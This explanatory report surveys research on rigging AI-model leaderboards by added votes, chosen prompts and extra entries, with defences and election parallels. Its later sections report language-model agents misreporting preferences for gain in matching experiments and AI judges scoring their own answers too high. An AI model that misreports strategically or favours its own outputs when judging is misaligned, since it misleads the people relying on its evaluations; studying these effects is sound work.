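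Suppose A beats B by 550 votes to 450, and B beats C by the same score. C is new and has been compared with A only 11 times, winning by six votes to five. The margins, as shares of the comparisons, are 1/10, 1/10 and 1/11. The formula for three-model cycles gives A and C 11/32 of the probability each and B 10/32. If one of the six people who voted for C over A had voted the other way, A would have beaten both rivals and won for certain. Reversing either of the other majorities would require 51 people to change their votes.

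One of those six voters might well want to cast the false vote. If she ranks the models C, A, B, it replaces a roughly even lottery among the three with a guaranteed win for A. She gains if the value she places on A is more than about 52% of the way from her value for B to her value for C.

Khalaf and colleagues reduce the influence of small counts with Laplace smoothing, which in its usual form adds one imaginary win to each side of every pair. The first real vote on a pair then moves its entry from 0 to 1/3 rather than 1. But smoothing never changes which model is ahead. In the example, C would lead A by seven to six instead of six to five, and one reversed vote would still make A the certain winner. An operator could instead collect more comparisons of new models before including them in the lottery. The hospital can avoid the problem by having all nine evaluators rank every model, so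 each pair has the same number of comparisons.

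## Experiments that add or change votes in leaderboard data

A few votes can decide the result between two models that few people have compared. Several groups of researchers have measured how far someone could move a chosen model up a leaderboard by adding votes or models. They all worked offline, on copies of real data or on simulated votes, and used Bradley–Terry rankings, in which a vote between two models can change the position of a third.

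### How a vote on two models moves a third

When evaluators compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry ranking orders the models by win rate, as the Borda count does. A model can therefore move up if it wins more comparisons or if a rival loses more, whichever model beats the rival.

Five evaluators on the panel rank the models A, B, C, and the other four rank them B, C, A. B comes first with 13 pairwise wins, ahead of A with 10 and C with 4. If four of A's five supporters falsely report that C is better than B, B drops to 9 wins and C rises to 8. A then comes first with the same 10 wins, although nobody changed a comparison that involves A.

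In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) expected AI leaderboards to inherit this weakness from the Borda count, which voting theorists have long known is easy to manipulate. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the ranking may not match the Borda count exactly when some pairs of models get more votes than others, as happens on real leaderboards. Even then, votes on other models affect a model's score, because the score depends on how strong its opponents look. If A has often beaten C, a false vote for C over B makes those wins count for more.

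Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. In one test, the model they wanted to promote rose five or six places even though none of the added comparisons included it.

### Adding false votes

Fleisig and colleagues used just over 100,000 votes on 55 models from LMArena, now called Arena. For each model in turn, they added up to 10,000 votes on random pairs, always choosing the answer that helped that model most. The largest gain was 20 places. Twenty-three models rose by more than ten places, and eight could reach the top five. Gains of two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 votes, or under 2% of the total.

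Finding the most helpful vote each time takes a lot of computing, so the researchers also tested a simpler rule, in which the manipulator votes for her model whenever it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two models shown. With this rule, the largest gain fell to 15 places, but 15 models could now reach the top five.

Min and colleagues worked with about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. By adding 20,000 votes, a little over 1% of the data, they raised their chosen models by about ten places on average. When the manipulator voted only in comparisons involving her own model, the average gain was four places.

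These results assume that the manipulator knows which models she is voting on. Leaderboards hide the names until people have voted, but a determined user can often identify the models. Min and colleagues ran a more realistic test with 25 models, about 23,000 votes and imperfect identification. Their best strategy raised four models by about five places on average, while voting only on the chosen model raised them by about two.

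*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 3,127 votes would move the fifth-placed model to first, while 381 would lift the last-placed model by four places. Low-ranked models usually have fewer honest votes to outweigh. Because the site picks the models in each comparison at random, the manipulator would have to start about 206,000 comparisons to cast those 3,127 votes.

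Gains measured in leaderboard places look larger than they are because many models have nearly the same score. Hays and colleagues note that Arena's top model beat the model in 20th place only 58% of the time. In Fleisig and colleagues' data, the best predictor of how far false votes could lift a model was the number of rivals up to 50 points above it. A model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of comparisons.

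Fleisig and colleagues also varied the size of the data, from a quarter of the original to twice as much. Manipulating the same share of the votes produced about the same gains, so the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so 2% would be more than 100,000. Applying the result to Arena is a long extrapolation, because the largest dataset they tested had about 200,000 votes, many of them repeats.

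### Choosing the prompts

A manipulator can also promote a model while voting honestly. If the model does better in one language than in others, she can write all her prompts in that language and vote for whichever answer is better. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by finding each model's best language and adding as many as 10,000 copies of votes on prompts in that language. Models rose by up to 15 places, as Reka Core did with Hungarian prompts, going from 33rd to 18th. As few as 500 extra votes had some effect. Sorting the prompts by other traits, such as whether they called for creativity or mathematics, gave gains of up to 14 places.

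The language results may be too high. Fleisig and colleagues accepted any language with at least 20 votes, so a model's results in its best language may be partly due to chance. Copying those votes repeated any lucky results, whereas a real manipulator would have to collect new votes.

### Entering extra models

A developer can raise its model's rank by entering other models that lose to it but beat its rivals. Fleisig and colleagues added up to ten copies of whichever existing model helped most. The largest gain was again 15 places, from 19th to 4th, but most gains were between one and seven places. When they combined extra entries with favourable prompts, the largest gain was 45 places, but only nine models rose by more than ten.

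This would be harder on the real site. An average model in the dataset took part in about 3,600 comparisons, so ten copies would need about 36,000 more votes from other users. Arena's policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also limits the leaderboard to publicly available models entered by their own developers. So a company couldn't submit ten copies of a competitor's model, though it might release several weak models of its own.

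Hays and colleagues studied how a developer could promote a model by entering copies of it. They took Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths, simulated votes from those scores, and added one to five copies of one model at a time. A single copy raised some models by seven places or more.

These gains come from luck, because each copy collects its own votes and the developer benefits from whichever copy scores highest. The effect was largest on Arena's specialised leaderboards for coding, expert prompts and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. Copies helped much less on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes per pair. The top models also gained little, partly because they had few places left to climb.

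In the earlier hospital example, copies of C helped B because the evaluators disagreed about which models were better, so more votes wouldn't have removed the effect. In Hays and colleagues' simulations, everyone judges by the same standard, and the advantage from copies disappears as votes accumulate unless the models are equally good.

### Which of these Gibbard's theorem covers

Gibbard's theorem concerns an evaluator with one ballot who misreports her preferences. None of these experiments measured what she could gain by doing this. With 100,000 votes in the data, her vote would rarely change a model's rank.

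Gibbard's theorem takes the voters and the options as given, so it doesn't apply to ballot stuffing, picking favourable prompts or entering extra models. These tactics may not involve lying either. Someone who truly prefers B and votes for it 10,000 times is stuffing the ballot box, but she has reported her opinion correctly each time. A person who picks favourable prompts can also be honest, and a developer that enters extra models needn't vote.

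For the same reason, a strategyproof rule does not protect against ballot stuffing. Suppose a leaderboard collects 100,000 ballots, each naming a favourite, and draws one at random to choose the winner. Someone who supplied 10,000 of them has a one-in-ten chance of deciding the result, even if every other evaluator ranks her model last. Under a maximal lottery, her model would have no chance of winning in that case.

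In a close contest, random dictatorship limits the damage from added ballots better than a maximal lottery does. Suppose 90,000 honest evaluators prefer A to B by 47,000 to 43,000, and someone adds 10,000 ballots for B. B's chance of being chosen rises from 48% to 53% under random dictatorship, and from 0% to 100% under a maximal lottery.

Random dictatorship offers some protection against extra entries. Entering a new model never raises A's chance of being chosen, because the new model can take first-place votes from A but can't give it any. A's developer can still gain by entering a second model if it attracts people who would have chosen a competitor.

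The hospital can avoid most of these problems by inviting nine people it knows, giving each person one ballot, and choosing the test letters and the list of models itself. The main remaining problem would then be the kind of misreporting that Gibbard studied. An organisation that relies on a public leaderboard can't control these things.

### What carries over to maximal lotteries

No published study seems to have tested vote rigging on a maximal lottery computed from leaderboard votes. The closest evidence is Kim and colleagues' experiment with film rankings, in which groups gained little on average by lying. Khalaf and colleagues used LMArena votes but added no false ones. The discussion below therefore relies on the known properties of maximal lotteries.

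The copies in Fleisig and colleagues' experiment would have little effect because they had exactly the same results as the original model and would only share its probability. Khalaf and colleagues proved that this also holds for inferior copies that do no better than the original against any opponent. That covers many cases in which a developer leaves old versions on the leaderboard.

The advantage that Hays and colleagues found in entering copies of a model is harder to remove. Suppose two developers each enter one equally good model, so each has an even chance of ranking first. If one developer enters a second copy, which collects its own votes, all three entries have the same chance, and that developer's chance rises from a half to two-thirds. Exact copies end up with different records because different people vote on them. Hays and colleagues use this kind of example against Bradley–Terry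 rankings, but the reasoning applies to any rule that treats all models alike.

False votes on other models should matter less. In the panel of five against four, the lottery already picks A with certainty, and it would still do so after A's supporters lied about B and C. Votes that lift a model from 30th place to 10th on a Bradley–Terry leaderboard would probably achieve nothing under a maximal lottery, because a model in 10th place usually has no chance of being chosen. If the leading models form a cycle, however, a manipulator's most useful vote may be one that doesn't involve her own model.

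A manipulator's obvious target is a close contest involving the leader. In Khalaf and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Pro led o4 Mini by at most 48 votes, so with 49 extra votes for o4 Mini, Gemini would no longer have been certain to win. But the manipulator can't choose which models she sees. If the site drew all 253 pairs equally often, she would need about 12,400 comparisons to see this pair 49 times.

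Choosing favourable prompts could work even better against a maximal lottery than against a Bradley–Terry ranking, because a small change in the mix of languages can sometimes change the lottery sharply. Khalaf and colleagues' robust lotteries might help. Someone who supplies a tenth of the votes, all in one language, changes the mix by at most a tenth, and a robust lottery can be set to allow for changes of that size. It protects only against extra honest votes, because false votes would also change the margins within that language.

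### Defences against extra votes

Operators can make votes harder to cast. Huang and colleagues, who worked with Arena's developers, report that the site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. They didn't measure how much these checks would limit changes in rank, but they estimate that an attack would cost about $440 without any defences. If the site refused to count repeated prompts, each comparison would cost the attacker roughly $2.20, so the 206,000 comparisons needed to move a model from fifth to first would cost about $450,000, which a large developer could still afford.

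Min and colleagues measured the effect of screening for suspicious votes. They first suspended users who gave the same non-committal response many times in a row, as someone might who cared about only one model. This removed about 80% of the gain from that strategy but did not stop people who vote on every pair.

A more general test compares each user's votes with those of typical users. It detected several kinds of manipulation, but was much less effective when the manipulator mixed in some ordinary votes. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly inaccurate scores, so that anyone who votes according to the public ranking to look normal will also copy its errors. Larger errors make manipulators easier to catch but make the leaderboard less useful to everyone else.

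Min and colleagues also tried discarding every win by a model that the existing scores gave less than a 30% chance of winning. This reduced the average gain from their strongest strategy from about ten places to six. The filter also removes honest votes. A model that should win 25% of its comparisons against a stronger rival would get no credit for those wins, so the leaders would look better than they are.

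### Defences against extra entries and chosen prompts

Fleisig and colleagues propose giving more weight to wins by models that already do well. They borrow the idea from the Pacific island of Nauru, whose elections use a version of the Borda count that gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count, and researchers have documented strategic voting and strategic nominations there. The same tactics occur in Nauru but seem to work far less well.

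In the leaderboard version, a setting called β controls how much the extra weight matters. At zero the ranking is the usual one. With β = 0.75, a win by the tenth-best model counts about a third as much as a win by the best. Fleisig and colleagues measured how many places each model could gain from extra entries:

| β | Average gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 |
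| 0.50 | 2.63 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 |

They prefer β = 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. Setting β = 0.5 lowers both the largest and the average gain and changes the original ranking less, so an operator more worried about ordinary cases than extreme ones might choose it instead. They didn't test whether the new weights help against false votes or chosen prompts.

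Hays and colleagues propose a different method, You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer ranks its own models before the votes come in. If a model then scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, the site lowers its score to match. When a developer enters two copies of a model, the copy it ranks second can't finish with a higher score than the first, so the developer doesn't benefit from a lucky result for the second copy. In simulations where developers ranked their models correctly, the average gain from copies fell to about zero, though some models could still rise by around two places. The final rankings were also more accurate.

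This defence relies on the developer's ranking of its own models, which the developer may also want to falsify. Suppose a developer has a proprietary model and a slightly weaker open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and cares mainly about coming first among open-weight models. If it ranks the two honestly, an unlucky score for the proprietary model will lower the open-weight model's score, so the developer may do better by reversing the order. Hays and colleagues proved that a variant that makes the corrections separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, provided that the developer enters each model only once.

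To limit the effect of chosen prompts, Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and weighting each group equally, so that thousands of extra votes in Hungarian wouldn't count for more than the original few. They haven't tested this. It could also make false votes more powerful, because a language with 20 votes would count as much as English, and a manipulator could change that language's results with very few votes.

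### How Arena has responded

In an early 2025 note included in Huang and colleagues' paper, Arena's developers said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is weak evidence that there were none, since the experiments suggest that careful manipulation would be hard to spot. Arena doesn't seem to have replied publicly to Fleisig and colleagues.

Arena did reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study that criticised how the site lets developers test models privately. The Decoder reported that the study called for limiting how many versions a developer can submit at one time and for keeping every tested version visible. Arena defended the platform's integrity and said it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. This also gives the top models more votes, which makes them harder to displace.

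Arena's current policy still lets developers test several variants before release. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after the release. Hays and colleagues note that if the public ranking uses only fresh votes, developers gain no advantage from a variant that scored well by luck in private testing. The policy also requires a listed model to stay available for at least 30 days, which makes entering copies less convenient. Arena may retire older versions when a newer one appears.

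## Whether human and AI evaluators misreport when it pays

Evaluators who could gain by lying will do so only if they want the gain, notice the opportunity and are willing to lie. Nobody seems to have studied whether this happens on panels that compare AI systems. The nearest evidence comes from political elections, experiments with language models and the records of public leaderboards.

### How often voters act on an incentive

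Strategic voting is hard to measure because a false ballot looks like an honest one. German elections make it easier because each voter casts one vote for a local candidate and another for a party list. A small party's local candidate rarely has a chance, but its list votes count as long as the party clears the 5% threshold. Researchers can treat the list vote as sincere and look for people who desert their party's candidate in the local contest. They estimate that around 30% of voters are strategic, rising to around 45% in one contentious year. The share was only 9% where none of the local front-runners came from an allied party. Many people will apparently cast a false ballot to help an ally, but far fewer will do so to choose between opponents.

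A natural experiment in Andalusia, Spain, found that 9% of voters voted strategically when they had the opportunity. Before Britain's 2019 general election, a YouGov poll suggested that 19% of voters would vote tactically. That figure is a share of all voters, including those whose favourite was already a front-runner and who had no reason to vote for anyone else.

Many voters who could vote strategically don't. But others do, even though they gain almost nothing by it, since one vote rarely decides a seat. Small gains therefore don't guarantee that the members of a panel of thousands will be honest.

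Misreporting is easy in these elections, though, because polls show which candidates have little chance of winning, and the voter just picks the front-runner she dislikes less. To gain from misreporting under a maximal lottery, she may have to vote against her favourite even though it still has a good chance of winning, and probably fewer people would think of that. A laboratory experiment could test this by paying participants according to which option wins, so that the researchers know everyone's true ranking. No published experiment of this kind seems to have used a maximal lottery.

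### Kiribati and Nauru

The best-documented case of strategic voting by a small group is the Kiribati parliament's selection of presidential candidates, which Reilly (2002) describes in *Social Choice in the South Seas*. Each member ranked four names, giving them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the four highest scorers went on to a national election.

In 1991 eight people sought nomination. Two groups of members, the government and an independent group called Waaki ae Boou, agreed to support each other's candidates and to give no help to the popular leaders of the other two groups. The table shows the points each candidate received, and what the same ballots would have produced with Nauru's weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4:

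| Candidate | Group | Kiribati's weights | Nauru's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teannaki | Government | 78 | 19.3 |
| Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 69 | 16.6 |
| Boanareke | Government | 68 | 11.3 |
| Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 63 | 10.8 |
| Tito | Opposition | 53 | 12.2 |
| Bamatang | Opposition | 32 | 5.6 |
| Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 25 | 4.2 |
| Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 22 | 5.5 |

Tito, the opposition leader, came fifth and missed the ballot. Boanareke and Tinga got on the ballot without any first preferences, then went home to their islands and didn't campaign. Teannaki became president, and the two of them together won less than 10% of the national vote. Nobody recorded the members' true opinions, but it is hard to believe that 25 of the 41 thought one of these two men would make the second-best president.

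With Nauru's weights, Tito would have taken Tinga's place. The two groups could still have kept him out, since 28 members ranked Teannaki or Teiwaki first. If those 28 had rotated the four allied names evenly through their rankings, each name would have earned 14.6 points. But half of them would have had to rank a minor candidate first, which would be hard to get politicians to do.

Nauru adopted its weights in 1971 to simplify the count and still uses them. Reilly found no evidence of damaging strategic voting there, but also very little evidence that it was absent. The two countries also differ in their voters. Kiribati's were 41 politicians in organised groups, whereas Nauru's are ordinary citizens in districts of a few hundred people, with no formal parties. Reilly thinks strategic voting is unlikely to succeed in mass elections because it takes so much information and coordination. The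 contrast between the two countries therefore gives only weak support to the leaderboard defence that Fleisig and colleagues modelled on Nauru.

### Whether language models find profitable lies

Language models often judge other models' answers, so their behaviour as voters matters too. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options. The prompt gives the model a ranking to treat as its own, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. A program checks every ballot the model could cast to find any that would get it a better result than an honest one. Half of the elections contain such a ballot.

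The benchmark covers five rules: most first places, the Borda count, approval voting, instant-runoff voting (which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places) and the Copeland rule. All five pick one winner without using chance, so the benchmark doesn't test maximal lotteries. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report no results for language models yet, only baselines for later comparison. Where a profitable lie exists, a random ballot is one 22% of the time, ranging from 13% under the Borda count to 30% under instant-runoff voting. Where lying can't help, random ballots still differ from the honest one in 93% of elections. A skilled strategist would find profitable lies more often than random ballots do, and would vote honestly when lying can't help.

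Those rates don't show which rules are easiest to exploit in practice. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. The Borda count was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate and instant-runoff voting was comparatively hard, the reverse of the order for random ballots.

The benchmark's results will also reflect models' skill at manipulation more than their inclination to manipulate. Two of its four prompts tell the model to get the best winner it can, and a third tells it to vote sincerely. The fourth reminds the model that honest voting matters and then asks for a ballot. This prompt comes closest to testing what a model does without being asked to manipulate.

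*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports on a setting related to voting, in which language-model agents submitted rankings and a procedure matched them with partners. One procedure, the Boston mechanism, favours agents who rank a partner first, so an agent that fails to get its first choice can lose its second as well. Agents that misreported their preferences under this procedure got partners they liked better than those they would have had if everyone had been honest. Under two strategyproof procedures, one of them random serial dictatorship, the agents mostly told the truth.

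This suggests that models can respond to an incentive to lie when they know everyone's preferences. It doesn't show how much each agent gained from its own lie, because the comparison is with the case where all the agents are honest, so some of the gain may have come from the others' lies.

### AI judges that favour their own answers

There is much more evidence that AI judges favour their own answers. But a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores with separate "gold" judgments of the same answers.

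*Play Favorites* (2025) controls statistically for answer quality and still finds that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The bias was about as large as a 0.02 score difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could decide a close contest.

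Estimates of AI judges' self-preference vary widely. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge gave its own family a win rate 3.8 percentage points higher than other judges did, while a Qwen judge gave its own family a win rate 2.8 points lower. *UDA* (2025) reports a far wider range, from −38% to +90%, on a set of prompts called Arena Hard. The studies use different models, tasks and measures, so a hospital couldn't apply a correction from one of them to its own judges.

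*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), the study closest to the hospital's problem, tested AI models as judges of medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even without knowing which model wrote it. The bias persisted when the researchers revealed the names, and removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken it. The paper attributes the blind result to each model's preference for its own kind of output.

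Excluding a judge's votes on its own answers may not be enough to prevent bias, because related models can share its preferences. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies a panel that excludes these votes and still has to correct for relationships between models in the same family.

An AI judge that prefers its own style and ranks it first is biased but isn't misreporting, and the same is true of the evaluator who wants her employer's model to win. A strategic judge would change its report if the selection rule or the other judges' votes changed, even if the answers stayed the same. Under a maximal lottery, it might even vote against its own answer when the majority preferences form a cycle. These studies were designed to measure bias, so they don't show whether AI judges also misreport strategically.

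### Stakes and incidents on public leaderboards

Developers have reason to care about rankings, which Fleisig and colleagues say affect publicity, funding and revenue. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on LMArena before it released Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the paper.

Meta then entered an experimental version of Llama 4 that reached second place. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, LMArena revealed that Meta had tuned this version to appeal to human voters. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the public model, which lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena tightened its rules afterwards. This account contains no evidence of false votes, and people may well have preferred the answers they voted for.

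Betting also gives outsiders a stake. Polymarket and Kalshi run monthly markets on which model or company leads the Arena leaderboard. DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* put Polymarket's volume for March 2026 at $10.44 million. Volume counts every trade, so the amount anyone could win by changing the result is smaller. The timing may matter more to a manipulator, because a bettor, unlike a developer who wants a lasting lead, needs the lead only when the market checks the leaderboard. For the December 2026 markets, DeFi Rate reports that Kalshi checks at 10 a.m. Eastern time on the 31st and Polymarket at noon.

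An anonymous forum user claimed to have profited from such bets by rigging votes. LMArena disputed the claim, and no public evidence seems to settle it.

LMArena has removed suspicious votes, but its records don't show that anyone was trying to promote a model. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* states that in September 2025 it began filtering out users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It describes their votes as arbitrary, and doesn't give a number or allege fraud. Two months earlier, LMArena had strengthened its filters for repeated prompts, which remove about 10% of votes, and for prompts that try to reveal a model's identity, which affect less than 4%. Users may try to identify a model out of curiosity as well as to rig votes.

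### Nine colleagues or an anonymous crowd

The hospital's panel is more like Kiribati's parliament than a public leaderboard. Its nine members are colleagues who may know each other's opinions, and a single false ballot can shift a model's chances by ten percentage points or more. One of them may also advise a developer or have built a project around its model. The French Academy of Sciences had a similar problem when it used the Borda count for its own elections and members learned to manipulate it. Borda is said to have replied that his method was meant only for honest men. The Academy gave the method up, partly because of the manipulation.

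Evaluators who work together also risk more by misreporting than strangers do. An evaluator who ranks a plainly worse model first may have to explain the ranking to her colleagues, and she may care more about the patients than about which supplier wins. No study seems to have measured the net effect of these pressures on an expert panel.

On a public leaderboard, most visitors have no stake in the result, can barely affect it and don't know how others have voted. The risk comes from the few who have a stake and are prepared to vote thousands of times or recruit others. A survey finding that 99% of visitors were honest would be little evidence that the operator could catch the rest.

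Researchers could test for strategic misreporting by asking many small panels to compare the same models under different rules. They would tell half the panels that a maximal lottery will choose the model, and the other half that a vote between two randomly drawn models will. The second rule gives evaluators no reason to lie about any comparison, so a systematic difference between the two groups' rankings would suggest strategic voting. A single hospital with nine evaluators couldn't learn much this way, because ordinary disagreement between panels would hide all but the largest effects.
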